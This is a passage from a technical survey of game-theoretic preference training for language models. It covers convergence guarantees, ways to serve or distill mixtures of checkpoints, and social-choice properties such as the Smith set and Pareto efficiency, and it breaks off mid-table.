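Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, prove an explicit convergence rate for the last iterate of optimistic multiplicative weights. They assume that some Nash policy gives every response positive probability, instead of assuming that the Nash policy is unique. If there are several Nash policies, the last iterate converges to the one closest to the starting policy in KL divergence.

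The theorem covers two phases. During the burn-in phase, the policy may oscillate and some responses may become very rare. Their probabilities then recover exponentially, but from very small values. After the burn-in, the divergence falls exponentially.

The improvement over Wei's result is large. Wei's burn-in bound, in the form that Chen and colleagues give for a uniform start, contains the factor n^(4/ε), where n is the number of responses and ε is the smallest probability in the Nash policy. With three responses and a smallest probability of 3/11, this factor is about ten million. With eleven equally likely responses, it is over 10⁴⁵.

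The new bound is polynomial but still grows quickly. It contains n² and 1/ε⁶, and ε can be at most 1/n if every response has positive probability, so the bound grows at least as fast as n⁸, all else being equal. For 1,000 responses, n⁸ is 10²⁴, and the number of possible responses grows exponentially with their length. The bound is an upper limit, so actual runs may converge much sooner.

Chen and colleagues also cite a result that rules out a single convergence rate for all games. For a broad class of algorithms that includes optimistic multiplicative weights, the last iterate can converge arbitrarily slowly even when each player has only two options. An exponential rate is compatible with this result because the constants in the rate depend on the game.

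### Full support is a strong assumption

The support condition that Liu and colleagues describe as mild is weaker than the limits on log-probabilities that DNO and INPO assume, but it is still demanding for a language model. A model that samples from its full distribution gives every string a positive probability. If a Nash policy does the same, every string ties with it, including random characters. No such Nash policy can exist if the judge reliably rejects nonsense.

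The condition also rules out any prompt with a Condorcet winner, because the Nash policy then gives only one response. It can fail among good responses too. If the number of responses is even, almost no set of preference probabilities has a Nash policy with full support. With four responses, for example, let m_ij be the probability that response i beats response j, minus 1/2. Full support requires

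m₁₂m₃₄ − m₁₃m₂₄ + m₁₄m₂₃ = 0,

and a tiny change in one preference breaks this equality.

Fortunately, COMAL's exact updates don't always need the assumption. If y* beats every other response at least 1/2 + Δ of the time, the equation for the fall in divergence implies

Δ × (sum over rounds of the probability outside y*) ≤ τK.

The sum is finite, so the last iterate converges to y*. With K = 200, Δ = 0.1 and τ = 0.1, y* has a probability of at least 80% after at most 1,000 outer rounds, if each round is solved exactly. A smaller τ reduces the number of outer rounds but makes each one harder to solve. The same equation can be used to prove convergence whenever the Nash policy is unique, which it is for almost all preference probabilities.

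MPO's theorem likewise doesn't require the Nash policy to have full support, only the starting policy. Requiring full support of the Nash policy is a more serious limitation for Chen and colleagues' result, because their explicit rate depends on the smallest probability in that policy.

### From probability tables to neural networks

All the theorems so far assume a policy is a table with one adjustable entry per response. In a neural network, changing the probability of one response also changes the probabilities of many others. The objective is then no longer convex in the network's weights, and the proofs above do not apply.

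Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) study this case in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*. They start with ordinary self-play, which samples two responses from the model and takes a gradient step based on which one wins. They show that these updates are the same as those of an online version of IPO, up to scaling and clipping.

The theorem requires that the policy change smoothly with its parameters and that the gradient be large whenever the policy is far from optimal against the current opponent, up to an error term for the network's limitations. Without the second condition, training could stop at a poor policy where the gradient is zero. Both conditions hold for a probability table with suitable clipping and for certain well-behaved families of policies. It is unknown whether they hold for a large language model.

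The basic method also needs a sufficiently strong KL penalty, because the opponent changes with every update. Tiapkin and colleagues remove this requirement by adding a second penalty for moving away from a recent version of the policy. The practical variant, Nash Prox, instead penalizes moving away from a running average of past versions.

The method of Tiapkin and colleagues looks similar to COMAL, but it always regularizes toward the original reference policy. Its last iterate therefore converges to the regularized equilibrium, not to a Nash policy of the original game. Their analysis treats the network more realistically, but it loses the guarantee of at least a 50% win rate against any policy.

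EGPO uses a loss for which one gradient step matches one theoretical update. This is meant to avoid fitting a separate loss to completion in each round, since small errors in these fits accumulate. But Tiapkin and colleagues point out that this equivalence requires response pairs drawn uniformly from all possible responses. Nearly all such pairs would be meaningless text.

| Method | Limit of the last iterate | Rate | Main assumptions |
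|---|---|---|---|
| COMAL | Nash policy | No rate in outer rounds | A Nash policy with the starting model's support; exact or very accurate inner solutions |
| MPO | Nash policy | No rate in outer rounds | Starting policy gives every response positive probability |
| EGPO | Regularized equilibrium | Exponential; order 1/ε for the original game | Exact win rates |
| ONPO, NeurIPS version | Nash policy | Exponential, with an unspecified base | Unique Nash policy; exact win rates; η ≤ 1/8 |
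| Optimistic multiplicative weights, Chen and colleagues | Nash policy closest to the start | Exponential after a burn-in | A Nash policy with full support; exact win rates |
| Proximal Point Nash Learning | Regularized equilibrium | High-probability convergence | Well-behaved parametrization; sampled comparisons |

### What survives sampling noise

A language model's win rates are always estimates. Zhang and colleagues note that measuring one response's win rate to within 10 percentage points takes more than 100 comparisons. ONPO fits a loss to pairs of responses instead of estimating each win rate separately, but noise in the comparisons between them still affects the update.

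With noise, EGPO's last iterate still approaches π_τ at an exponential rate, but a constant error of order σ²/(ητ²) remains, where σ² measures the variance of the noise. Reducing τ by a factor of ten brings π_τ closer to a Nash policy but increases this error by a factor of 100 unless the win-rate estimates improve. The penalty must therefore be weak enough to limit the bias and strong enough to limit the error from noise.

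Without a penalty, smaller steps do not solve the problem. Near the Nash policy, a look-ahead step reduces the divergence by a fraction proportional to η², while noise adds an amount also proportional to η², so the two balance at a level that does not depend on η. In the three-response game with 100 comparisons per response and round, this level is a divergence of about 0.02, or an exploitability of roughly 2 to 7 points. More comparisons per round would reduce it, as would a look-ahead step much larger than the real one.

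Tiapkin and colleagues use more comparisons. Their error bound for self-play gradients falls roughly as 1/t after t updates, apart from errors due to the network and biased gradients, but the batch size must grow in proportion to t. The total number of comparisons, n, therefore grows as t², so the bound falls roughly as 1/√n, apart from the same errors.

How fast the last iterate can converge also depends on what the learner observes. Under bandit feedback, the most restrictive setting, each player observes only its own choice and the outcome. Results from 2026 show that last-iterate rates in this setting are slower in general than average-iterate rates. A player has to try responses that seem worse, which makes its current policy worse, and it cannot tell whether a loss comes from its own response or from a change in the opponent.

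If both players' choices are visible, the last iterate recovers a convergence rate of order 1/√t. Preference training meets this condition because the system has access to both responses in every comparison, so it can attribute each result to a particular pair.

A simple method shows why this helps. Suppose we compare every pair of responses N times, estimate the preference probabilities and compute the Nash policy of the estimated game. If every estimate is within ε of the true probability, this policy's true worst-case win rate is at least 50% − ε, so its exploitability is at most ε. This bound falls as 1/√N. For the three-response game, about 960 comparisons per pair guarantee an exploitability of at most 5 points with 95% confidence. The method is infeasible for all possible texts because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of responses.

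### Making the average the last iterate

An average-iterate guarantee can also be converted into a last-iterate one. In *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, Cai and colleagues run an ordinary learning algorithm in the background, but each player plays the average of the strategies the algorithm has produced so far, so the last strategy played is that average.

The background algorithm still needs to know how responses perform against its own latest policy π_t, and the players only observe results against the average. Because win rates are linear in the opponent's probabilities, subtraction recovers the missing numbers. If A_t is the average of π₁ to π_t, then

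P(y beats π_t) = t × P(y beats A_t) − (t − 1) × P(y beats A_{t−1}).

With exact win rates, the background algorithm behaves as it would in ordinary self-play. If it is optimistic multiplicative weights, the last iterate converges at the average's rate, which is of order 1/T. If the win rates are noisy, the formula multiplies the error in round t by about t, so an error of one percentage point in round 100 becomes about 100 points.

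Self-play on a language model can avoid this subtraction because the developer can sample from π_t directly. The reduction then amounts to training the policies as usual and serving their average. The average now counts as the last iterate, but the final checkpoint of the background algorithm still contains only π_T. To benefit from the guarantee, a developer must either keep all the checkpoints or find one network that reproduces their average.

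## Can the mixture be served as one model?

The mixture gives every response a probability, so it is a single policy, and in principle one network can reproduce it exactly. Averaging the checkpoints' weights or their next-token probabilities does not generally reproduce the mixture. The simplest exact method is to keep the checkpoints and pick one at random for each response.

### Collapsing a mixture into one policy

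Swamy and colleagues write that they "never need to explicitly maintain a distribution over policies". They assume a convex policy class, one that contains every weighted average of its members. If a distribution picks policy π with probability p(π), the single policy that replaces it gives response y the probability

p̃(y) = sum over π of p(π) × π(y).

Win rates are linear in these probabilities, so p̃ has the same win rate against every rival as the original distribution, and therefore the same exploitability.

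This formula averages the probabilities of whole responses. But Swamy and colleagues define a policy as a rule for choosing the next action in each state, and averaging those rules with fixed weights gives a different policy. Suppose responses have two tokens, and one checkpoint always chooses A while another always chooses B. Their equal mixture writes AA half the time and BB half the time. If we average their next-token probabilities instead, each token is equally likely to be A or B, so the model writes AA, AB, BA and BB a quarter of the time each.

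The policy with averaged next-token probabilities can perform much worse than the mixture. If AA and BB tie with each other and always beat the hybrids AB and BA, the mixture has a worst-case win rate of 50%, while the averaged policy has a win rate of 25% against AA.

The mixture does have a correct step-by-step version. Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that in a finite game where players remember all their earlier moves and what they knew at each one, a player who picks a complete plan at random before the game can produce the same outcome probabilities by randomizing separately at each move. A language model meets the memory condition as long as the prompt and the response so far fit in its context window. A robot controller that receives only the robot's current position and speed may not meet it, because different histories can lead to the same position and speed.

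Kuhn's theorem guarantees that a single policy can match the mixture's response probabilities, but not that a given network can represent that policy. The set of all distributions over responses is convex, but the set that a given network can represent usually isn't. For example, a network that chooses each token without looking at the previous ones can represent "always AA" and "always BB", but not their equal mixture.

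### The exact next-token rule

Let s be the text so far and π_t(s) the probability that checkpoint t begins its response with s. The mixture begins with s with probability

(π₁(s) + … + π_T(s))/T,

and it begins with s followed by the token v with probability

(π₁(s)π₁(v | s) + … + π_T(s)π_T(v | s))/T.

Dividing the second expression by the first gives the probability of v after s:

P(v | s) = sum over t of w_t(s) × π_t(v | s), where w_t(s) = π_t(s)/(π₁(s) + … + π_T(s)).

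The checkpoints' predictions are still averaged, but each checkpoint's weight depends on the probability it gave to the text so far. By Bayes' rule, w_t(s) is the probability that checkpoint t is writing, given that text. In the example above, if the first token is A, the weight of "always B" falls to zero, so the second token is also A. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (Heinrich and Silver, 2016) uses the same rule to average strategies in poker.

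The weights usually shift only gradually as the text grows. Suppose two equally weighted checkpoints choose A at each position with probabilities of 90% and 20%. The first token is A 55% of the time. After an A, the weights become 82% and 18%, so the probability of a second A is 77%. The mixture therefore writes AA 42.5% of the time, which is the average of the checkpoints' own probabilities, 81% and 4%. If the weights stayed equal, it would write AA only 30% of the time.

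Over a long response, the mixture weights tend to concentrate on one checkpoint. If the KL divergence from the checkpoint generating the text to another checkpoint averages 0.05 nats per token, the expected log-odds in favor of the first reach 10 after 200 tokens, which corresponds to odds of about 22,000 to 1. The mixture then continues the text almost exactly as one checkpoint would.

The rule also implies that a single network can always represent the mixture. It could contain all T checkpoints and a small component that computes the weights. But this network would be about T times as large as one checkpoint and require about T times as much computation per token.

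### Drawing one checkpoint per response

Sampling from the mixture takes much less computation than calculating its next-token probabilities. A server can pick one checkpoint at random and use only that checkpoint to generate the whole response. This procedure follows the definition of the mixture, so it introduces no error.

Poker programs have used it for years. Their standard training method, counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), has the same difficulty as self-play on preferences, because the average strategy converges to an equilibrium but in most versions the latest strategy does not. In *Single Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, Steinberger (2019) stores the network from every round, draws one at the start of each game and uses it until the game ends. His method gives later rounds more weight, but it also works with equal weights. He proves that an opponent cannot tell from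 the play whether the program draws one network per game or computes the exact average at every move.

Liu and colleagues state in the COMAL paper that averaging the outputs of several language models "requires serving all LLMs simultaneously". They call this inefficient and say they knew of no implementation as of October 2024. The requirement holds for a system that computes the averaged next-token probabilities, since every checkpoint has to score every token, but not for one that only has to produce responses. Steinberger points out that his method never needs all the networks in memory at once, and that the computation per move does not grow with the number of stored networks.

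Munos and colleagues mention in passing that one could sample from an ordinary mixture by selecting a policy at random and using it to generate the whole sequence. They make this contrast when explaining why the geometric mixture in Nash-MD is hard to sample from. Their main objection to ordinary mixtures is the memory needed to store past policies.

This objection is more serious for longer runs. Steinberger's poker networks have fewer than 100,000 parameters each, and 25,000 such networks would fit in 10 gigabytes. An eight-billion-parameter language model takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Three checkpoints of that model need about 48 gigabytes, which fits easily on a disk, but 10,000 need about 160 terabytes.

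Besides disk space, serving a mixture can take more memory or time, depending on how many machines the service has. A busy service that already runs many copies of a model can put a different checkpoint on each machine, with little change in total computation. A service with one machine must either hold several checkpoints in memory or load them on demand, and it can process fewer requests together because they go to different models. For three or four checkpoints, these are ordinary engineering problems and don't seem prohibitive.

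The server has to draw a checkpoint once for each unit that raters compare. If they compare single responses, it can draw again for every response, even within one conversation. If they compare whole conversations, one checkpoint should generate all the model's turns. Otherwise the conversation can mix the behavior of several checkpoints, like the hybrids AB and BA.

### Averaging the weights

A developer who wants one ordinary model could average the checkpoints' weights. This takes almost no compute and produces a network of the same size as the original. But a network's probabilities are not linear in its weights, so the averaged network is generally not equivalent to the mixture.

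Suppose a model chooses between two responses and has a single weight, the logit (the logarithm of the odds) of the first response. If the weight is 0 in one checkpoint and 4 in another, they give the first response probabilities of 50% and 98%. An equal mixture of the two checkpoints gives it 74%, but a model with the averaged weight of 2 gives it 88%.

The error shrinks quickly when the checkpoints are similar. With logits of 1.9 and 2.1, the averaged weight again gives 88.08%, while the mixture gives 88.04%. The averaged model is a first-order approximation to the mixture, so halving the distance between the checkpoints cuts the error to about a quarter. But there is little reason to mix checkpoints this similar, since any one of them has nearly the same win rates as the mixture. The mixture matters most when training goes in cycles and the checkpoints are far apart.

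In the earlier example of eleven rounds in the three-response game, four checkpoints give the highest probability to a, three to b and four to c. In the table, each checkpoint gives its top response the stated probability and splits the rest equally between the other two. The right-hand columns show the result of averaging the checkpoints' log-probabilities and renormalizing, which is what weight averaging does if logits are linear in the weights.

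| Probability of each favorite | Mixture (a, b, c) | Exploitability | Averaged logits (a, b, c) | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 36.3%, 27.5%, 36.3% | 0.1 points | 37.6%, 24.8%, 37.6% | 1.4 points |
| 99.99% | 36.4%, 27.3%, 36.4% | 0.0 points | 41.6%, 16.9%, 41.6% | 5.7 points |

The mixture barely changes between the rows, but averaging the logits exaggerates the small majority for a and c, increasingly so as the checkpoints become more certain. In the limit, the averaged model never answers b, and its exploitability is 15 points. Averaging the weights of a deep network adds a further error of unknown size and direction, because the logits are not linear in the weights.

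Munos and colleagues tried weight averaging in Nash-EMA, a variant of their method that keeps an exponential moving average (EMA) of the model's weights. After each update, the new average is β times the old average plus 1 − β times the current weights. The model with the averaged weights serves as the opponent in training, replacing the mixture of past policies used in fictitious play, an older method. Munos and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees that the averaged model matches the mixture, but they rely on earlier deep learning work suggesting that it could be a reasonable first-order approximation.

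The moving average favors recent updates, so even a perfect approximation would differ from the mixture in the averaging theorems. The experiments used β = 0.999 and β = 0.9995 for 10,000 updates. About 63% of the weight falls on the last 1,000 updates when β = 0.999 and on the last 2,000 when β = 0.9995.

Munos and colleagues tested whether averaging helped by having a large language model compare summaries from the averaged model with summaries from the last iterate of the same run. The averaged model won 65.9% of comparisons with β = 0.9995 and 48.0% with β = 0.999, with a margin of error of 2.3 points, so it was clearly better in the first run and about equal in the second. They suggest that the approximation may not suit this setting, because both versions of Nash-EMA lost to the better Nash-MD models. We can't tell from their data whether this is right, since none of the 14 models they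 compared drew its responses from a random past checkpoint. The gain at β = 0.9995 could also come from weight averaging smoothing out noise in the updates, without bringing the model any closer to the mixture.

A later paper, *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), uses both kinds of average. It trains a model against several opponents at once, and in one version these are the model's own past policies. The update starts from the opponents' geometric mixture, which averages their log-probabilities. It then rewards each response for its average win rate against them, which equals its win rate against their ordinary mixture. Past policies therefore influence training, but each update fits one new network and is not meant to reproduce the mixture.

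### Training one model on the mixture's responses

Distillation trains a new network, the student, to imitate the mixture. The developer repeatedly draws a checkpoint at random and samples a response from it, then trains the student to predict the responses. Heinrich and Silver did this in poker with a program that trained one network to find good replies to its opponents and another to imitate its own past behavior. Play approached an equilibrium in Leduc, a small poker game with a six-card deck. The imitation data had to represent the whole run, because training diverged when they kept only a recent window of behavior.

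Sampling whole responses also applies the weights in the next-token rule automatically. A checkpoint that rarely begins with the text s contributes few examples that begin with s, so it has little influence on what the student learns to write after s. The same is true if the student learns from full next-token probabilities instead of single tokens, as long as those probabilities come from the checkpoint that wrote the text. If the developer instead averages all the checkpoints' predictions equally at every token, the student learns to write AB and BA.

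An imperfect student loses a limited amount. Its win rate against any rival differs from the mixture's by at most their total variation distance and so, by Pinsker's inequality again, by at most √(D/2), where D is the KL divergence from the mixture to the student. D is also what training on the mixture's responses reduces. It is the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over the mixture's responses, so for responses of n tokens with an average divergence of d per token,

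exploitability of the student ≤ exploitability of the mixture + √(nd/2).

For a 200-token response, a divergence of 0.001 nats per token allows a loss of up to 32 percentage points. At 0.01 nats the formula gives 100 points, which is no limit. Keeping the possible loss to 5 points requires a divergence of at most 0.000025 nats per token, or a fifth of that for a 1,000-token response.

A developer can estimate D by sampling responses from the mixture. For each response, the developer averages the probabilities that all the checkpoints assign to it, which gives the mixture's probability, and divides that by the student's probability. The average logarithm of this ratio across the responses estimates D. This requires every checkpoint, but only once and offline.

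The actual loss can be much smaller than the bound, because many errors hardly affect win rates. A student that chooses "large" where the mixture would choose "big" may be far from the mixture in total variation but still be just as hard to beat. The bound is loose even in the three-response game. If a student copies the Nash policy but moves 5 percentage points of probability from b to a, the total variation distance is 5 points and the exploitability is 2 points.

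The evidence from poker favors routing over distillation. In *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2018), a separate network learns to imitate the average strategy. Steinberger compared this approach with his own, routing, using the same underlying networks, so the two differed only in how they represented the average. Routing had lower exploitability in Leduc, even though he chose settings that favored distillation, and it also beat distillation in direct play. He proves that, with limited data, even a student that fits its training set perfectly may not match the average. *DREAM* (2020) also describes routing as exact and the extra disk space it needs as minor.

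Game researchers nevertheless still distill. *Offline Fictitious Self-Play for Competitive Games* (2024) explains that updating the average strategy exactly requires visiting every situation in the game, which takes too much computation in large games, and that supervised learning on stored play avoids this. *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2025) also trains a separate network for the average strategy. For a language model, the choice depends on whether it is more practical to store checkpoints permanently or to train a student once and accept an error that is hard to bound usefully.

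### How many samples a mixture needs

A developer could also replace the mixture with a fixed list of its responses to a prompt and serve one at random. *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory* (Lipton and Young, 1994) proves that such a list can be short. If the rival has N possible responses, some list of about ln N/(2ε²) responses, with repeats allowed, has an exploitability of at most ε.

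In the proof, a list of k responses is drawn at random from a Nash policy. Against any one rival response, the list's average win rate falls short of 50% by ε or more with probability at most e^(−2kε²). With N rival responses, the probability that this happens against at least one of them is at most N × e^(−2kε²). This bound is below 1 once k exceeds ln N/(2ε²), so some list must fall short by less than ε against every rival. If the responses are drawn from the mixture instead, the same argument limits how much more exploitable such a list is than the mixture.

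For N = 1,000 and ε = 0.05, the formula gives about 1,400 draws. A random list of that length may not work, but about 2,300 draws are enough for 99% confidence. With only 1,000 responses, storing their probabilities would be simpler. The list saves storage in larger games, since a million possible responses require only about 2,800 draws.

For unrestricted text, the logarithm is still large. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible 200-token responses, and the formula gives about 460,000 draws per prompt. *On the Number of Iterations for Dantzig-Wolfe Optimization and Packing-Covering Approximation Algorithms* proves that, for some games, Lipton and Young's bound is the best possible up to a constant factor. A list is therefore practical only for common prompts and a limited set of rivals. Someone who can still draw from the checkpoints can serve new draws directly instead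 of using a list.

The result also shows how much the total variation bound can overstate the loss from distillation. A list of 2,300 long responses contains almost none of the texts the mixture could produce, so its total variation distance from the mixture may be close to 1. Yet its exploitability against any 1,000 rival responses fixed in advance is very likely to be within 5 points of the mixture's.

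The same reasoning applies to checkpoints. If a developer keeps a random sample of k checkpoints and serves their mixture, the expected increase in exploitability is at most √(ln N/(2k)). This bound also holds for the average over prompts, so more prompts don't require a larger sample. With N = 1,000 rival responses per prompt, the bound is 5 points for 1,400 checkpoints and 19 points for 100. *DREAM* mentions keeping such a sample to save disk space, but Steinberger found that performance in Leduc got worse when he did so.

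A mixture of a few checkpoints spread evenly over a cycle can be far less exploitable than the bound suggests. In the 35-round run in the three-response game, the best single policy has an exploitability of 7.1 points, an equal mixture of all 35 policies has 1.4, and an equal mixture of just π₁₀, π₂₀ and π₃₀ has 2.9. With a language model, the cycles would probably have different lengths on different prompts, so three checkpoints that are evenly spaced for one prompt might fall at nearly the same point in the cycle for another.

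## What is left when each prompt gets one sampled response?

A user who sends a prompt usually sees one response, whether the server runs the final checkpoint or draws a checkpoint from a mixture. The 50% guarantee applies to a Nash policy before it draws that response. If there is no Condorcet winner, every response the policy could draw loses to some other response in at least half of their comparisons. Two weaker guarantees still hold after the draw. The response belongs to a top group whose members each beat every response outside it, and no alternative is preferred to it by every rater.

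### Four draws behind the 50%

Every comparison that counts towards a win rate involves four random draws:

- the prompt, from a fixed distribution
- the policy's own response
- the rival's response
- the rater, or the verdict of a judge whose choices vary.

The definition of the win rate averages over the first three, and the fourth is already part of the preference model P.

An exact Nash policy wins at least 50% of comparisons whichever prompt or rival response we fix, but this may not hold once we fix its own response. In the three-response game, the Nash policy wins 50% of comparisons with a rival that always answers b, but its win rate is 10% once it has drawn a and 90% once it has drawn c.

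The guarantee can also fail for a fixed rater. Take the earlier population, split equally among the rankings y1, y2, y3; y2, y3, y1; and y3, y1, y2. The Nash policy gives each response a third of the time and ties with "always y1" over the whole population. Counting identical responses as half a win, it wins a sixth of the comparisons judged by the first group, whose favorite is y1, five sixths of those judged by the second, and half of those judged by the third.

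### A rival who sees the response

A rival who commits to a response before the draw holds the Nash policy to

min over y' of (average over y of P(y beats y')),

which is 50%. A rival who first sees the response can choose a different reply to each one, so the minimum moves inside the average:

average over y of (min over y' of P(y beats y')).

In the three-response game, this rival answers a with b, b with c and c with a. The Nash policy then wins (4 × 10% + 3 × 10% + 4 × 20%)/11, or 13.6% of the time, while always giving c wins 20%. Randomizing cannot help against this rival, because an average of the responses' worst-case win rates never exceeds the highest of them.

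Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, build a training method around this second game. The Leader gives a response, and the Follower sees it before replying. In the usual Stackelberg game in economics, the Follower knows only the Leader's probabilities, not the response drawn from them. That knowledge alone doesn't hurt a Nash policy, whose guarantee already covers the best reply to its probabilities, so a developer can publish the policy's weights without weakening the guarantee. Caching one response per prompt, or sampling with a fixed random seed, does weaken it, because a rival can then find out the response in advance.

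People face something like the second game whenever they ask a model to improve a draft. Pásztor and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, to play both Leader and Follower. As the Follower, it received the prompt, the Leader's response and an instruction to improve that response. A preference model fitted to HelpSteer2, a set of 11,826 dialogues with human ratings, judged the results. The Follower's revisions beat the Leader's originals in 60.5% of comparisons. When the Follower revised responses from a model trained with Nash-MD, its revisions beat those originals 60.0% of the time.

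Nearly all of this gain seems to come from a second attempt at the task rather than from countering a particular answer. When the Follower revised the Leader's responses without seeing the Nash-MD model's, it still beat the Nash-MD model 59.4% of the time, while the Leader's unrevised responses won only 50.3%. Leader and Follower together also form an ordinary policy that commits to its response without seeing the opponent's, so the Nash-MD checkpoint had an exploitability of at least 9.4 points under that judge.

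Revision can make responses worse in ways that the judge does not measure. In a larger experiment with an eight-billion-parameter model, the Follower had a length-controlled win rate of 44.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 35.0% for the Leader. But on IFEval, which automatically checks whether a model has followed instructions, the Follower's accuracy was 61.9%, compared with 71.7% for the Leader.

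### What holds for most prompts

A trained policy is at best close to a Nash policy, and its exploitability is an average over prompts. A small average still limits the share of prompts on which the policy is highly exploitable. If the average is ε, then for any δ > 0, at most a share ε/δ of prompts can have exploitability above δ. This follows from Markov's inequality, because exploitability is never negative on any prompt.

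If the average exploitability is 1 point, at most 10% of prompts can be above 10 points. Nearly that many could be, if the rest were close to zero. At the extreme, 2% of prompts could have the maximum exploitability of 50 points, and the policy would lose every comparison on them.

These shares refer to the prompt distribution in the theorem. If no prompt is more than c times as common among a product's users as in that distribution, the average exploitability for those users is at most cε. This bound does not protect a user whose questions all come from a rare category. A category that makes up 1% of the prompts adds at most half a percentage point to the overall average exploitability, even if the policy loses every comparison there.

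An exact Nash policy also guarantees that, against any rival fixed in advance, a sampled response has at least a one-in-three chance of winning 25% or more of its comparisons. Let w be the response's win rate against that rival, and let p be the probability that w is at least 25%. Because w is never above 1, its average is at most p + 0.25(1 − p). That average is also at least 1/2, so p must be at least one third.

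Over many responses, an exact Nash policy's win rate is unlikely to fall far below the guaranteed 50%. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 independent comparisons with a fixed rival, drawing a new response each time. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the policy wins fewer than 45% of them is at most e^−5, or about 0.7%. The guarantee is therefore useful for predicting a service's overall record, but much less useful for predicting how any one answer will compare.

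### The Smith set

Voting theorists call the top group mentioned earlier the Smith set. It is the smallest nonempty set whose members all beat every response outside it. Such a set always exists, because the set of all responses trivially qualifies. There is only one smallest set, because if two qualifying sets each had a member that the other lacked, those two members would have to beat each other, which is impossible.

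Liu and colleagues showed that a Nash policy gives only responses in the Smith set, assuming there are no ties. The following argument works without that assumption and also covers approximate Nash policies. Let Δ be the largest number such that every response in the Smith set beats every response outside it at least 1/2 + Δ of the time. Let m be the probability that policy π gives a response outside the set.

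Now consider a rival that copies π but draws again whenever the result falls outside the Smith set. When π's own response is inside, the two have the same distribution and the rival wins half the time. When it is outside, the rival wins at least 1/2 + Δ of the time. Overall, the rival wins at least

(1 − m) × 1/2 + m × (1/2 + Δ) = 1/2 + mΔ.

Since π's exploitability ε is at least mΔ,

m ≤ ε/Δ.

If π never outputs a member of the Smith set, the rival can use any member and the same bound holds. An exact Nash policy has ε = 0, so m = 0.

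With an exploitability of 1 point and a margin of 10 points, at most 10% of the responses come from outside the Smith set. Narrow margins make the bound useless. For example, if the three-response game also includes the earlier response d, which beats a, b and c 51% of the time each, the Smith set contains only d. A policy that never produces d and gives the other three their old Nash probabilities has an exploitability of 1 point, yet none of its responses belongs to the Smith set.

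The regularized equilibrium has exploitability at most τK, so it gives outside responses with probability at most τK/Δ. With K = 200 and INPO's τ of about 0.0017, τK is about 0.34, so the bound is informative only if the boundary margins exceed 34 points.

If the response on the screen is in the Smith set, the user knows that any response that beats it is also in the set. But the set can be large, and in the original three-response game it contains all three responses. Liu and colleagues point out that in some random models of majority preference, a single cycle almost always includes every response once there are many of them. They see this as a sign that Nash methods can preserve many opinions, but it also means that Smith-set membership may be a very weak standard of quality.

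A Nash policy can leave out responses in the Smith set. In the paper's four-response example, y4 is in the Smith set and beats y1 two times in three, but the only Nash policy returns y1, y2 and y3 a third of the time each and never returns y4. This mixture beats y4 five times in nine.

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, ask how much the result depends on using win probabilities as payoffs. They replace each probability t with a payoff Ψ(t). If Ψ is continuous at 1/2, the solution always stays within the Smith set exactly when

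Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2) for every t, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for t below 1/2.

Log-odds satisfy both conditions. The first condition requires the payoffs in the two directions to balance. Shi and colleagues warn that several preference models in use don't guarantee this, because their probabilities for the two orders of a pair may not sum to one. Averaging the two orders restores the balance.

### When every rater agrees

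The Smith set can contain a response that every rater considers worse than some other response. Three raters with the following rankings show how:

- y1, y2, y3, y4
- y2, y3, y4, y1
- y3, y4, y1, y2

All three prefer y3 to y4. But y4 beats y1 by two to one, y1 beats y2 and y2 beats y3, so all four responses are in the Smith set.

An outcome is Pareto efficient if no alternative is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) lists Pareto efficiency among the properties a designer might want from an alignment method. A swap argument shows that Nash policies have this property when P comes from raters with consistent rankings.

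Suppose every rater prefers y to z, but a policy π gives z with probability m. A rival copies π and replaces every z with y. Any rater who prefers z to some third response also prefers y to it, so the swap never hurts the rival. When π itself gives z, the swap turns a tie into a certain win. The rival therefore wins at least 1/2 + m²/2 of the time, and

m ≤ √(2ε).

An exact Nash policy never gives z. In the example above, it gives y1, y2 and y3 each a third of the time. A policy with an exploitability of half a point could still give a unanimously worse response up to 10% of the time.

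A policy π cannot be a Nash policy if some other policy π' gives every rater at least as high a chance of getting one of their k favorite responses, for every k, and gives at least one rater a higher chance for some k. Each rater would then prefer π' in at least half of its comparisons with π, and at least one rater would prefer it in more than half, so π' would beat π overall.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues base their case for maximal lotteries on other results from social choice theory, including clone consistency. If a response is copied and raters treat the copy the same way as the original, only the way the copies share their probability changes. This matters for language models, which can express nearly the same answer in many ways. Swamy and colleagues note that if two groups of raters have the same Nash policy, it is also a Nash policy for the merged group, which is useful for combining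 datasets.

### Does randomizing serve a divided population?

A Nash policy randomizes only when no response has majority support against all the others, which makes two claims about Nash methods too strong. Swamy and colleagues argue that a randomized policy can't please everyone all the time but never leaves a large part of the population "consistently unhappy". Liu and colleagues similarly describe Nash methods as a way to preserve minority preferences.

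When there are two responses and the population splits 51 to 49 over which is better, the Nash policy always gives the majority's choice, so the other 49% never get theirs. Even an exact tie does not require randomizing, because always giving the first response is then a Nash policy, just as an even split is.

An example with three colors from Maura-Rivero and colleagues shows the same problem. Two people rank red first, green second and blue last, while three rank blue first, red second and green last. Reward-based training favors red, because red wins the most comparisons in total. The Nash policy always gives blue, because a majority prefers it to each of the other colors. Maura-Rivero and colleagues count this in favor of maximal lotteries, and it is what majority rule requires. But two of the five people always get their last choice, whereas red would give everyone their first or second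 choice.

When preferences form a cycle, the Nash policy randomizes, but not in proportion to the size of each group. Suppose 40% of raters rank the responses A, B, C, 35% rank them B, C, A and 25% rank them C, A, B. A formula in the paper by Pásztor and colleagues gives the Nash probabilities.

| Ranking | Share of raters | Gets first choice | Gets second choice | Gets last choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
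| A, B, C | 40% | 50% | 20% | 30% |
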